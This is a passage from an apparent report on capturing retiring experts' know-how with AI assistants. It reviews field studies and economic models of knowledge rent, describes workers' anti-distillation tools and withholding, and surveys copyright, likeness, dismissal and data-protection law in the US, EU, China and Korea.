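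The year-end maths test showed no significant improvement. This is only weak evidence against the assistant, because pupils saw a different tutor from one lesson to the next and most had few lessons with a tutor who used it. More importantly, the control group had no AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the teachers' reasoning from the effect of what any capable language model would have suggested.

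### Customer support and the chats of top performers

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 technical support agents at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. They answered questions by text, in conversations that averaged about 40 minutes.

In late 2020 and early 2021 the company gave some of the agents an AI assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to those of the top performers. This let the assistant learn habits that are hard to write down as rules, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

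With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed on average. Agents with less than a month's experience resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year's experience did not improve. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly.

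New agents started at about 1.8 resolutions per hour. Without the assistant they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, but agents who had it from the start took two. After two months, they had closed the whole gap with unassisted colleagues who had eight to ten months' experience, a transfer share of 100%. Those colleagues were only modestly expert, however, and the share would probably be lower if measured against the top performers, whose conversations supplied many of the lessons.

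Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial. Agents who received it were already doing better than those who never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this by comparing each agent's results before and after getting the assistant, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results. The curves for newcomers come from comparing different people, so the 100% is only a rough estimate.

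It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the top performers. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) presents the study as a case of skilled workers' know-how becoming an organisational resource. This has some support, because less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. But the assistant also gave quick access to the company's existing documents, and its developers had separately trained it to express empathy. To isolate the experts' contribution, the company would have had to give some agents a version trained without the top performers' conversations.

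The top performers gained little. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly, perhaps because accepting an adequate suggestion was easier than thinking of a better one. They nevertheless followed the suggestions more often over time. This could eventually weaken the assistant, since its developers keep training it on the top performers' conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this weakening during the study.

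The company in the study was spreading the methods of current employees, and nobody was taking over from a particular expert. Around 60% of agents in the industry leave each year. Employers could also use the same tool to cut jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company in the study could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours.

### What workers keep when the tool fails

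A novice may perform well with an AI assistant because it has taught them something or because it is doing the difficult part. The transfer share is the same in both cases, but in the second the employer depends on the software and the novice learns nothing they can use on the next problem.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the AI assistant to measure how agents worked without it. Technical failures at the AI company occasionally stopped the assistant for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents finished conversations 15% to 25% faster than before they had the assistant. Agents who had used it for only a month were barely faster, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely kept their speed during outages, and those who had mostly ignored it showed no gain.

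We would expect this pattern if people learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. The estimates are shaky, though, because outages were rare and the conversations during them may have been unusual. The estimated gain was larger when the assistant was broken than when it was working (10% to 15%), which is more likely noise than a real effect. Speed was also the only result available for individual conversations, so the agents may have stayed fast while their answers got worse.

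Other kinds of work may teach less. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Experts more often split up the task, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often handed over the task, copied the result and checked it only superficially. Working in ways that preserved understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished. Twenty people are too few to show how common this is, but the study suggests that an employer may have to accept less finished work from a replacement at first if the replacement is to understand the job later.

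### A randomised trial at Alibaba

A larger and more recent test had less favourable results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Its developers had trained it on past service conversations and order details. The paper does not report that they gave extra weight to the best agents' conversations, so the trial tested the company's pooled experience.

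Agents with access to the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but whole conversations were only 1.1% shorter. Their average customer rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change, though at 38% across the study it had plenty of room to fall.

Ni and colleagues explain that company rules limited what an agent could offer, and the assistant did not change those rules. An agent might see at once that a refund was the answer but lack the authority to give one. Employers could similarly pass on a retiring expert's knowledge without giving the replacement the authority to use it. If Ruth was effective partly because the shift manager trusted her to change over pumps without asking, a record of her reasoning will not give her replacement that trust.

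The effects varied widely around the averages. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents rated lowest before the trial. The gap between the lowest-rated and highest-rated fifths had been about 1.8 points, so the transfer share for ratings was around 45%. The same agents showed no measurable gain in solving the customer's problem, judged by repeat contacts. An employer's conclusion about whether the assistant had transferred skill would therefore depend on which measure it used.

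Ratings for the highest-rated fifth of agents fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem, even though these agents used the assistant less than anyone else. Agents at Alibaba handle several conversations at once, and the best ones seem to have responded to the assistant by switching between them more. They took longer to reply, and customers more often returned within ten minutes, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. In the American study, the assistant also slightly lowered the quality of top performers' work, so employers have some reason to give such tools to newcomers but not to experts.

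### Sales staff who taught each other

All these employers used software to pass know-how from experts to novices. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 field experiment that did not use such software, at an American call centre selling television, phone and internet services. Calls went to staff at random, yet a salesperson at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Managers and staff attributed part of the difference to knowledge, such as which products to bundle and what to offer a customer who failed a credit check.

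The researchers put 653 salespeople into four groups for a four-week programme and paired everyone with a colleague. In the first group, each pair filled in worksheets about their difficulties, asked each other for advice and wrote it down, then talked again over a free lunch. The second group received bonuses if the pair's sales rose. The third had both the meetings and the bonuses. In the fourth, the company only displayed the pairs' results.

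Revenue per call rose by 24% with the meetings and 13% with the bonuses, compared with pairs who had neither. Twenty weeks later the gain from the bonuses had disappeared, but people who had held meetings were still selling 18% to 21% more. *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, as later published in a journal, gives a more conservative estimate of the gain from the meetings, over 15%, which also lasted at least 20 weeks.

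Several details suggest that knowledge passed between the partners. Weak performers with a strong partner gained most. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice on selling, and the people whose worksheets contained it had the largest lasting gains. The improvement also lasted five months after the meetings ended. Extra effort is a poor explanation for that, though it would explain the short-lived effect of the bonuses.

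A salesperson at the 25th percentile who gained 18% to 21% would have closed about 40% of the gap to the 75th percentile. This estimate is rough because it applies the average gain to one point in the range. It is still similar to some of the results for AI, and the method needed only worksheets and lunches. The strong performers who helped weaker colleagues did not lose sales.

Sandvik and colleagues do not directly compare conversation with software, and they measure revenue, which can rise because staff sell customers things they do not need. Unlike a record, conversation lets the novice ask about the call that went wrong that morning, but the expert has to be there. A company with a year before a retirement could use both conversation and a record, and use the trainee's questions to find out what the record should contain.

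### Which kinds of work the evidence covers

The evidence that know-how transfers is strongest for conversations with customers and pupils about common problems. In this work, thousands of people do the same job, software records every word, and results are known within minutes or days. Studies of it find clearer transfer of speed and manner than of the ability to solve the underlying problem, and more transfer to weak performers than to average ones.

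Evidence on unusual problems is thinner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted support conversations by how common their subject was. The assistant saved about 10% of the time on the most common subjects, such as payroll and passwords, which agents already handled well. It saved 14% on moderately rare subjects and 11% on the rarest, but made no suggestion when it had too little to go on. These results offer limited encouragement to an employer worried about losing an expert in rare faults, because even the rarest tenth of the 3 million conversations is about 300,000. The study did not test anything as rare as a fault that one engineer saw once in thirty years.

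No published trial of skilled manual work seems to have compared an expert, novices given the expert's know-how and novices without it on the same task. Neither the robot assembly tests nor the studies of surgical training made that comparison. It also seems to be missing for judgements whose results appear only after months or years, such as which supplier to trust, and for knowledge that depends on a person's standing with colleagues and customers.

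The studies also leave out the case employers describe most often, in which one expert leaves and one person or system takes over. None of the workplace trials examined what happens after the experts have gone, when there may be nobody left to correct the advice as products and machines change. Four weeks at Alibaba and seven weeks of tutoring are too short to show the advice getting worse for this reason.

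An employer can collect some of the missing evidence. Before Ruth retires, the plant could have her work through simulated faults that her interviews did not cover, including a few that occur only every few years. It could give the same faults to trainees with and without the record, and repeat the test with new trainees a year later. With only a handful of trainees the results would be imprecise, but they would show if the record barely helped. If Ruth leaves before being tested, the plant can still find out whether the record helps trainees, but not how far short of her ability they fall.

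## Why workers share or withhold what they know

The tutors and call-centre staff in these experiments risked little by helping novices. Workers have more to lose if they have knowledge rent, the extra pay or job security that comes from being able to do what others cannot.

### The price of disclosure

Suppose a press setter earns $20,000 a year more than he could earn without his special skill, and would lose this premium once a cheaper colleague could do the job from a record. If R is the rent per year and n is the number of years he would otherwise have kept it, then to be no worse off he needs about

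price of disclosure = R × n

The worker would want $40,000 to share what he knows if he were two years from retirement, and $300,000 if he were fifteen years from it. Discounting future income at 5% a year lowers these figures to about $37,000 and $208,000.

People near retirement are therefore the cheapest to ask. An employer may need to pay someone leaving next month for little more than the interview time. Asking a mid-career setter the same questions means asking him to give up something worth several years' pay. The manager may use the same form for both and consider it routine.

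The formula is a simplification. A record that captures half the skill may destroy only part of the rent, and the rent would disappear anyway if the company scrapped the press. A retiree who hopes to return as a consultant still has a rent to protect. Some workers may also gain from a record of their skill. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model workers who can train an AI "twin" that helps them produce better work in their own style but may later replace them.

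A voluntary deal with the mid-career setter is difficult because the company may save no more than he loses. If replacing him saves it exactly $20,000 a year, it saves $300,000 over fifteen years but would have to pay him $300,000, leaving no gain to share. A deal makes sense if the record of his knowledge is worth more than the rent he would lose, for example because four other plants can use it. Otherwise the company profits only by getting the knowledge for less than the setter loses.

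The price a worker can get for his knowledge also depends on his colleagues. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) point out in *Labor as Capital* that one worker's data strengthen the firm's bargaining position against the others. If three setters have the same skill and one sells it, the other two lose the extra pay it earned them and receive nothing in return. Each therefore has a reason to sell first, even at a price that would leave all three worse off.

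### Why a promise of continued employment loses its force

An employer could offer the setter job security instead of cash, but sharing his knowledge makes him cheaper to dismiss. Once the company has a usable record, breaking the promise would save it $20,000 a year and cost it little, and he cannot take the knowledge back. Even if his manager is sincere, the next manager may see no reason to honour the promise.

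Paying a retiring worker in advance to teach a replacement shifts the risk to the employer, because the worker then has no reason to be thorough. Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, treat this as a problem of commitment on both sides. A court can hardly establish how much one person has taught another, so a contract that depends on it cannot be enforced.

In October 2026 the economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry published a model of a worker whose job ends once an AI system has learned to do it. *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises their results. The worker can cooperate, hold back effort or obstruct the training while continuing to do the ordinary job. Dismissal is a weak threat because it also ends the help the employer needs to finish the training. An employer who relies on wages alone may have to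 give the worker more and still accept slower training. In the model, a bonus on completion equal to the economic rent the worker would receive without AI removes both the extra cost and the delay.

The worker has to believe that the employer will pay the bonus, and depositing the money with a third party could help. Agreeing on when the training is complete is harder, because a system may pass its tests on common requests even if the worker has withheld what they know about rare ones.

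### Garicano and Rayo's model of slow teaching

When neither side can rely on promises, an expert can protect the value of knowledge by releasing it slowly. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) calculates how slowly the expert should release it. In the model, a novice has no savings and cannot borrow, so he can pay for training only with his work. The expert can pass on any amount of knowledge at any time, at no cost. Courts will not enforce promises to teach or to pay, and the novice can leave at any time with everything he has learned.

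An expert who taught everything on the first day would get nothing in return, because the novice would have no reason to stay. So the expert teaches part of the knowledge, lets the novice produce something with it, and takes that output in exchange for teaching the next part.

In a discussion paper with the same title, Garicano and Rayo (2013) begin with a two-step case. Teaching more in the first step lets the novice earn more, and so pay more in the second, but it also leaves him less knowledge to buy and makes leaving more attractive. If f(X) is what the novice can produce in one period with a share X of the knowledge, and δ is the value today of a dollar received one period later, the expert balances these effects best with a first instalment X₁ that satisfies f(X₁) = δ f(1).

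If the expert can use as many steps as she likes, the best path is

f(Xₜ) = f(1) / (e δᵗ⁻¹), up to period T = 1 + 1/|ln δ|

where e is about 2.718 and the expert rounds T to a whole number of periods. The first instalment is free and enables the novice to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of full output. After that his output grows at the rate of interest until he knows everything.

With yearly steps and an interest rate of 8%, the novice produces 37% of full output in the first year, 50% in the fifth, 74% in the tenth and 100% in the fourteenth. Until then, everything he produces goes to the expert. At the start, these payments are worth about 4.8 years of full output to her, compared with 0.9 if she taught everything in two steps. In the model, the novice could learn everything at once, so the delay wastes output. The delay is longer when both sides are more patient.

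Garicano and Rayo also argue that a novice who will compete with the expert for customers gets a smaller first instalment of knowledge and a longer apprenticeship. Training is shorter if the knowledge is useful mainly with equipment or a brand that the expert owns, because the novice gains less by leaving. Their evidence from real workplaces is largely anecdotal and includes complaints about the dull work law firms give junior lawyers.

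### When the employer pays for the transfer

In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert sets the terms and collects the payments. A retiring press setter's position differs because his employer wants the transfer and a better-trained novice may take work from him. Kuang and colleagues model this case. As the novice improves, the expert earns less and the employer earns more, but the employer sees how much the novice has learned only after a delay of one period.

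In the contract that is best for the employer, the expert teaches the first instalment of his knowledge without payment, because he could keep an advance whether or not he taught. Once the employer has checked what the novice learned, it pays the expert for the future income he lost by teaching it, and he teaches the next instalment. If the employer and the expert are only moderately patient, some of the knowledge never reaches the novice, because the employer would not keep a promise to pay for it.

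Retirement changes the result in Kuang and colleagues' model. When experts retire and novices replace them, every expert has taught everything he knows by the time he leaves, because a skilled successor can no longer hurt him. The transfer is also faster if bringing an untrained successor up to standard would cost the employer more, since the employer then has more to lose by breaking the arrangement. The model lets any amount of knowledge pass in one period, but a trainee may need months of practice, so an employer should not wait for the expert's final weeks.

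Several of these assumptions fail when an employer can record work directly. An expert can't slowly release ten years of emails that the company already has. An AI system does not take its training to a competitor, and it does not have to work in exchange for lessons. The employer also has money, and Garicano and Rayo show that a novice who starts with enough cash buys all the knowledge in the first period, at its full value. But a recording captures only what is visible in the work, and the expert still controls how quickly to share the rest.

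### Evidence on withholding

Psychologists call deliberately withholding something a colleague has asked for "knowledge hiding". Catherine Connelly and colleagues, who defined the term in 2012, found that people may give a vague or incomplete answer, pretend not to know, or offer a reason for refusing, such as confidentiality. They linked hiding to distrust of the person asking. An employer who asks for a record is in a somewhat different position from a colleague, because the employer can dismiss the worker afterwards.

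In a large online survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States, Cullen and colleagues made some participants aware that data from workplace monitoring can train AI systems to reproduce workers' expertise. These workers held back expertise out of concern for their careers. Cullen and colleagues call this rational, and it is consistent with the reasoning behind knowledge rent, but a survey cannot show how much people would leave out of a real handover.

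Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, studied something closer to a real decision. They recruited 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, and gave each a simulated task from their own field. Salespeople, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they were allowed to approve. Participants wrote down their decision and their reasoning, then answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned these responses into a draft skill file, which the participants could correct.

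The researchers then asked participants whether their organisation could reuse the material. They had randomly told some people that other professionals would use it and the rest that AI systems would. Of the 31 people told that professionals would use it, 30 agreed (97%), compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI systems would (77%). Participants who refused AI systems often said they feared losing control or being replaced, while those sharing with humans talked more about helping others.

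Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but its size is very uncertain because it rests on eight refusals. Three-quarters still agreed to reuse by AI. The participants were paid $10 for an online study, and nobody's job depended on the answer. People who believe they will lose their job because of a record may well refuse more often.

### What makes people more willing to share

Paying people to share knowledge has mixed results. In a 2005 survey of 154 managers at 27 Korean organisations, Gee-Woo Bock and colleagues found that those who expected rewards for sharing knowledge viewed it less favourably, though a survey cannot show that the rewards caused this attitude. In the call-centre experiment by Sandvik and colleagues, the gain from joint bonuses faded, whereas most of the gain from structured conversations lasted. Some knowledge evidently goes unshared because nobody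 asks for it. But neither study dealt with people paid to train their own replacements, for whom the size of the payment is likely to matter much more.

The evidence on job security also comes mainly from surveys. Kathryn Bartol and colleagues reported in 2009 that Chinese IT professionals who felt supported by their employer shared more knowledge, but only if they also felt secure in their jobs. This suggests that appeals to loyalty will do little to encourage sharing in a company that has just announced redundancies.

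Recognition may matter more when workers share knowledge with an AI system than with a person. Participants in Song's experiment expected to be more willing to share if they received credit and kept control over their material, and they expected this effect to be larger with AI systems than with humans. They disagreed about what credit should look like, and some preferred to remain anonymous. A field trial described in the AEA RCT Registry's *Creating AI Coworkers* is a stronger test of recognition. It randomly offers employees recognition, career advancement and intellectual property they can take with them if they create AI versions of themselves. The trial measures whether they sign up, so it will not by itself show how much of their skill they contribute. Because the three benefits are offered together, it also cannot separate the effect of credit from the effect of better career prospects.

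Pride in leaving something behind is a plausible motive for people about to retire, though nobody seems to have measured its effect on what they disclose. The nearest evidence is a 2005 survey of public-sector organisations by Atreyi Kankanhalli and colleagues, which found that people who enjoyed helping others contributed more to shared databases. Fear of losing power made no detectable difference, perhaps because many public employees have secure jobs. Someone who would gladly teach an apprentice may get less pleasure from filling in forms for a machine.

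### Training a replacement before leaving

Some employers tell workers they will be dismissed and then ask them to pass on what they know. In October 2014 Disney told about 250 technology employees in Orlando that they would lose their jobs, and an Indian outsourcing company supplied replacements for many of them. Julia Preston reported in The New York Times the following June that some of the employees had spent their last three months training these replacements. One said the newcomers recorded what he did in the first month, worked beside him in the second and took over in the third.

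Disney offered a bonus worth 10% of severance pay to laid-off workers who stayed for 90 days and performed their duties satisfactorily. For many, those duties included training their replacements. The company described the layoffs as part of a reorganisation that had created more jobs than it cut. Kuang and colleagues also cite a 2018 ProPublica investigation, which reported that IBM had required many of the older employees it was laying off to train their replacements.

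A company can pay less for a worker's knowledge if it decides to dismiss him before asking for it. A setter with fifteen years left who would lose $20,000 a year might want $300,000 to make himself replaceable. Once the company has decided to dismiss him, refusing will not bring back that income, so a few thousand dollars may be enough to make him cooperate. He would have more bargaining power if all the setters refused together, because the company might then have to postpone the change.

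The promise of a bonus is also more credible than a promise of continued employment, because the company can put the sum and date in writing. But the bonus rewards only what a manager can check, such as whether the setter attended the sessions and handed in his notes. The manager may not know that the setter left out a fault that occurs every five years.

Well-documented cases of employers making severance conditional on workers training an AI system are hard to find. In a related case in 2025, Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for 25 years, wrote and tested responses for a chatbot before the bank made her redundant along with 44 others. She said she had not realised she was training her replacement. The bank later reversed the redundancies and admitted it had misjudged how many staff it needed. Because Sullivan did not know her job was at stake, she had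 no reason to bargain or hold back. Her colleagues will probably be more careful if the bank asks them for similar help.

### Anti-distillation tools

In China, colleague.skill had made AI copies of office staff a popular joke, which gave workers plenty of warning. Within a week of its spread, Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, published a tool for employees whose managers tell them to write down their know-how for AI. Luo, Tang and Han report in *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* that the tool attracted more than 4 million views in four days. Deng described it as a defence against malicious uses of AI, not against AI itself. The view count does not measure how many people used the tool on a document they then handed in.

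ara.so's *Anti-Distill Skill Sanitizer* (2026) describes how such a tool works. A language model reads the worker's real skill file and labels each part as generic or as core knowledge. It then rewrites the core knowledge as professional-sounding filler. The worker submits this version to the company and keeps a private backup of everything the tool removed.

One published example is a rule about Redis, software that keeps data in memory for quick access. The original rule is "Redis keys must have TTL; PRs without it get rejected immediately." TTL, or time to live, sets when Redis deletes an item, and a PR is a proposed code change. Without an expiry time, old data can pile up until the memory is full. The tool turns this rule into "Caching usage follows team conventions." This is true, but programmers can't follow it unless they already know the convention.

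A longer example covers the release of new software. The original includes the name of the colleague in operations who controls an unwritten calendar of Friday release freezes, and an instruction to restart a faulty test server before measuring performance. It also explains that engineers must hold traffic to 200 requests a second because a script fails above 500 connections. The submitted version replaces that limit with a statement that they manage traffic "carefully".

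Users can choose how much to remove. In *Anti-distill Skill*, kokimemo recommends keeping about 80% of the core if the company reviews submissions thoroughly, 60% for ordinary use, and 40% if it checks only that employees have submitted something. Nobody has tested how much useful knowledge survives at each setting. Another developer's tool, keep-a-hand.skill, is more selective. According to Luo and colleagues, it helps workers hand over standard procedures while identifying and keeping skills that are harder to replace, such as critical judgement.

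This kind of withholding is hard for an employer to detect because nothing in the file is false. An AI agent that loads the file may fill the gap by assuming the company does what most others do. Workers with the largest knowledge rent have the most reason to withhold, so the most valuable material is likely to have the most omissions. Colleagues can suffer too, because the next engineer to run a performance test will not know about the faulty server.

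An employer can look for gaps in the file by asking a newcomer to use it for a few difficult tasks. It could also use the same kind of classifier to flag files that contain few names, numbers or exceptions. But workers could add harmless detail, and the employer would still not know what was missing.

### Whether passive recording avoids the problem

Recording people as they work makes their willingness to share a skill unnecessary when they cannot use the skill without showing it. A welder cannot hide the path of the torch from a sensor without welding worse, and an engineer who rejects code that lacks an expiry time leaves a record of every rejection. From enough of these records, an AI system could work out the Redis rule even if the engineer's skill file mentioned only "team conventions".

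Workers can withhold the reasons for their actions more easily than the actions themselves. If an engineer phones a colleague in operations to ask about a Friday freeze, the company's files may show only that the release took place on Monday. A welder can leave out what she saw in the molten metal. Workers who know they are being recorded can also move conversations off the company's systems, keep notes on paper and explain less in writing. Cullen's participants held back when they learned how monitoring data could be used. In Song's experiment, people who agreed to let AI reuse their material released their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning, partly because of sensitive information and the risk that a reader would misunderstand the context.

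Old files are less affected by withholding, because people wrote them before they had any reason to be guarded. Employers therefore have an incentive to use existing files, or to start recording before they announce why. They may get a fuller record that way, but only once. When employees find out, those who remain may write less in the messages and documents that their colleagues also rely on.

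## Ownership, consent and collective bargaining

An employer who uses old files because workers are reluctant to talk still needs a legal right to use those files. Ruth's records at the chemical plant contain four things that the law treats differently. Her shift log is a work document. The plant's exact pressure limits may be trade secrets. Her ability to tell a blocked strainer from a bad sensor is a general skill that she could use at any plant with similar pumps. Her voice on the interview recording is part of her identity.

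### Documents and trade secrets

American employers have the strongest claim to documents. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, the employer counts as the author of anything an employee writes within the scope of the job, unless the two have signed an agreement that says otherwise. In the European Union, a 2009 directive gives employers the economic rights in software their employees write, and national law covers everything else. In Germany, for example, the employee remains the author of a report and the employer receives the rights it needs for its business, so the two could dispute whether an old contract covers training an AI model.

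In China, Article 18 of the Copyright Law usually leaves the copyright with the employee and lets the employer use the work within its business. For software and engineering drawings made mainly with the employer's resources and under its responsibility, the employee keeps only the right to be named as author.

Copyright has limited relevance here because it protects wording, not know-how. The 1994 TRIPS agreement, which binds all three jurisdictions, excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation from copyright protection. Copying Ruth's emails to train a model may require permission from whoever owns the text, but anyone at the plant can read them and use her method.

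Trade secret law protects know-how if it is secret, valuable because it is secret, and guarded by reasonable precautions. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016), the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) and China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law all use roughly this test. The plant could therefore stop Ruth from giving its pressure limits to a competitor.

### General skill stays free, but the model stays too

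The plant could not stop her from using her skill. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), a chemist had developed cleaning formulas for one company and then made similar products for another. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the formulas were part of the technical knowledge he had acquired at work and was free to use. Employers may not use the EU directive to limit employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in the normal course of employment. China's Supreme People's Court went further in a 2009 case about a salesman who had left a kelp exporter, holding that skills accumulated at work, apart from trade secrets, are part of employees' personality and the basis of their ability to earn a living.

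All these rules protect workers' freedom to take a skill to another job, but none gives them a right to stop their former employer from using the same skill. Courts had little reason to consider such a right when employers could get a skill only by employing someone who had it. If the plant trains a model on Ruth's decisions, she can still work elsewhere, but the plant no longer has to hire anyone with her ability, and she has no obvious claim to payment.

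Extraction could even reduce Ruth's freedom. Employers often lose trade secret cases because they cannot say exactly what the secret is. A plant that has written down her method, marked the file confidential and restricted access to it would have a better argument that the method is a secret and not just her skill. She could answer that she knew the method before anyone wrote it down, but she would be arguing against a former employer with more money for lawyers.

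Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, reports that Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, distinguishes work data, which a company may own, from the broader capabilities an employee builds over years. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University wants employers and employees to settle the ownership of AI skills by contract until the law addresses it. A contract would make ownership clearer, but an employee who needs the job may have little choice but to sign.

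### Voice, likeness and manner

Workers have a better claim when a stand-in sounds or looks like them. In the United States, these claims fall mostly under state law. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an advertiser could be liable for hiring someone to imitate the singer Bette Midler's voice. A California law in force since 2025 voids some contract terms that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. A term is void if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the worker. The law covers realistic copies of a voice or appearance, so it would not help an engineer if a bot copied only how she makes decisions.

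In the EU, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and national courts protect personality rights. In 2025 a Berlin court awarded a dubbing actor €4,000 in notional licence fees after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos.

China's Civil Code forbids using technology to forge a person's likeness and extends similar protection to the voice. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this protection in the case of a voice artist whose audiobook recordings had been used to build a text-to-speech product. The media company that supplied the recordings owned the copyright in them, but the court held that this did not entitle the company to license an AI copy of her voice. The court awarded her 250,000 yuan.

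This reasoning would help the video editor Li Yao, who found her cloned voice in a former employer's advertisements after she resigned. According to Caixin Global, she spends evenings searching for the videos and reporting them, but new ones soon replace those the platforms delete. Proving that a company trained a model on one person's messages is much harder than finding a cloned voice, because the evidence is on the company's computers.

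Personality rights may also protect a recognisable style. At the gaming company in Shandong, the AI worker introduced itself as a named former employee's "digital avatar". Hou reports that the employee had consented. Without that consent, the company could have removed the name and personal mannerisms and kept the rules for doing the work, which were what it wanted. The personality claim would then have been weak.

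### Chinese rulings on dismissal

Chinese workers have had more success challenging dismissals than challenging the copying of their skills. Article 40 of the Labor Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a worker, with severance pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Employers have argued that AI is such a change.

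Beijing's labour authorities published a case in December 2025 in which arbitrators rejected this argument. A mapping company had moved from manual to AI-based data collection, closed a department and dismissed an employee surnamed Liu. The arbitrators treated the move as a business decision that was foreseeable and within the company's control, so it could not pass the risk on to Liu. They said the company should have tried renegotiation, training or a transfer first.

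In a case publicised in spring 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court reached a similar result for an employee surnamed Zhou, who checked the quality of AI answers. His employer said AI could now do his work and offered him a lower-ranked job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. He refused and lost his job. The court found that adopting AI did not meet the legal test and that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

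These decisions do not ban companies from replacing people with AI. Chinese courts do not treat such cases as binding precedents, and Article 41 of the same law allows mass layoffs because of major technological innovation if the employer has first tried changing contracts. Ordinary severance is one month's pay per year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully usually owes double. A worker with 15 years' service would receive 30 months' pay instead of 15, subject to a cap for high earners. The amount is the same whether or not the worker's know-how went into the AI system.

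The Personal Information Protection Law offers a way to object earlier. An employer may process staff data without consent if this is necessary for human resources management under properly adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Running a payroll clearly qualifies, but it is much harder to argue that building a permanent stand-in for someone who has resigned is necessary for managing that person.

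### Monitoring and works councils in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for using personal data, and may collect only the data needed for that purpose. Consent is rarely a sound legal basis at work, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Most employers would instead have to rely on their legitimate interests and show that these outweigh the effect on staff.

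The difference between preserving knowledge and replacing workers is legally important. A company that kept emails to run its projects and now wants to use them to train a system to stand in for workers has to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, including the possible consequences for the people involved. Keeping a retiring engineer's technical advice should be easier to justify than building a system to replace her colleagues, although no leading ruling seems to have compared the two.

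Regulators have acted against tracking like Meta's. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000. The company filmed staff continuously and used software that took regular screenshots and counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as idle time. Such fines are small, but an authority can also order a company to stop the tracking.

A workplace agreement does not remove these limits. An employee sued a German company, identified as K GmbH, which had tested new cloud software by copying in staff data, including more than its agreement with the works council allowed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must comply with the GDPR and that courts can review them fully. The employee later received €200 for losing control of his data.

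Works councils, elected bodies that represent employees at their workplace, can intervene before any harm occurs. A 2002 EU directive requires larger employers to inform and consult employee representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially. In Germany, an employer also needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology capable of monitoring staff, and a conciliation board decides if they cannot agree. A German company that wanted to record welders' movements with sensors would therefore normally have to negotiate with its works council first.

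Courts enforce consultation, but not for every AI tool. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's pilot of several AI tools because the company had started it before consultation ended. A year earlier, a Hamburg labour court had ruled against a works council. The monitoring rule did not apply because employees used ChatGPT through their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did.

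American employers have fewer such duties. Those with unionised staff must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, published *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*, which calls for worker input from research and development onwards, not just when an employer introduces a finished system.

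### The Korean dispute

South Korea's programme for recording master craftsmen made the use of workers' knowledge a national issue. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions, one of the country's two main union confederations, said the programme would turn the craftsmen's experience, intuition and judgement into data so that AI could replace them. SamSearch's *South Korea's MOTIE Launches AI Initiative to Transform Manufacturing Sector* reports that the federation also asked whether companies would keep all the profits and whether the contributors would be paid. SamSearch's *South Korea Invests in AI to Preserve Manufacturing Skills Amid Workforce Retirements* quotes it as supporting the general policy of using AI in factories but objecting that the government was pushing ahead without discussing job cuts.

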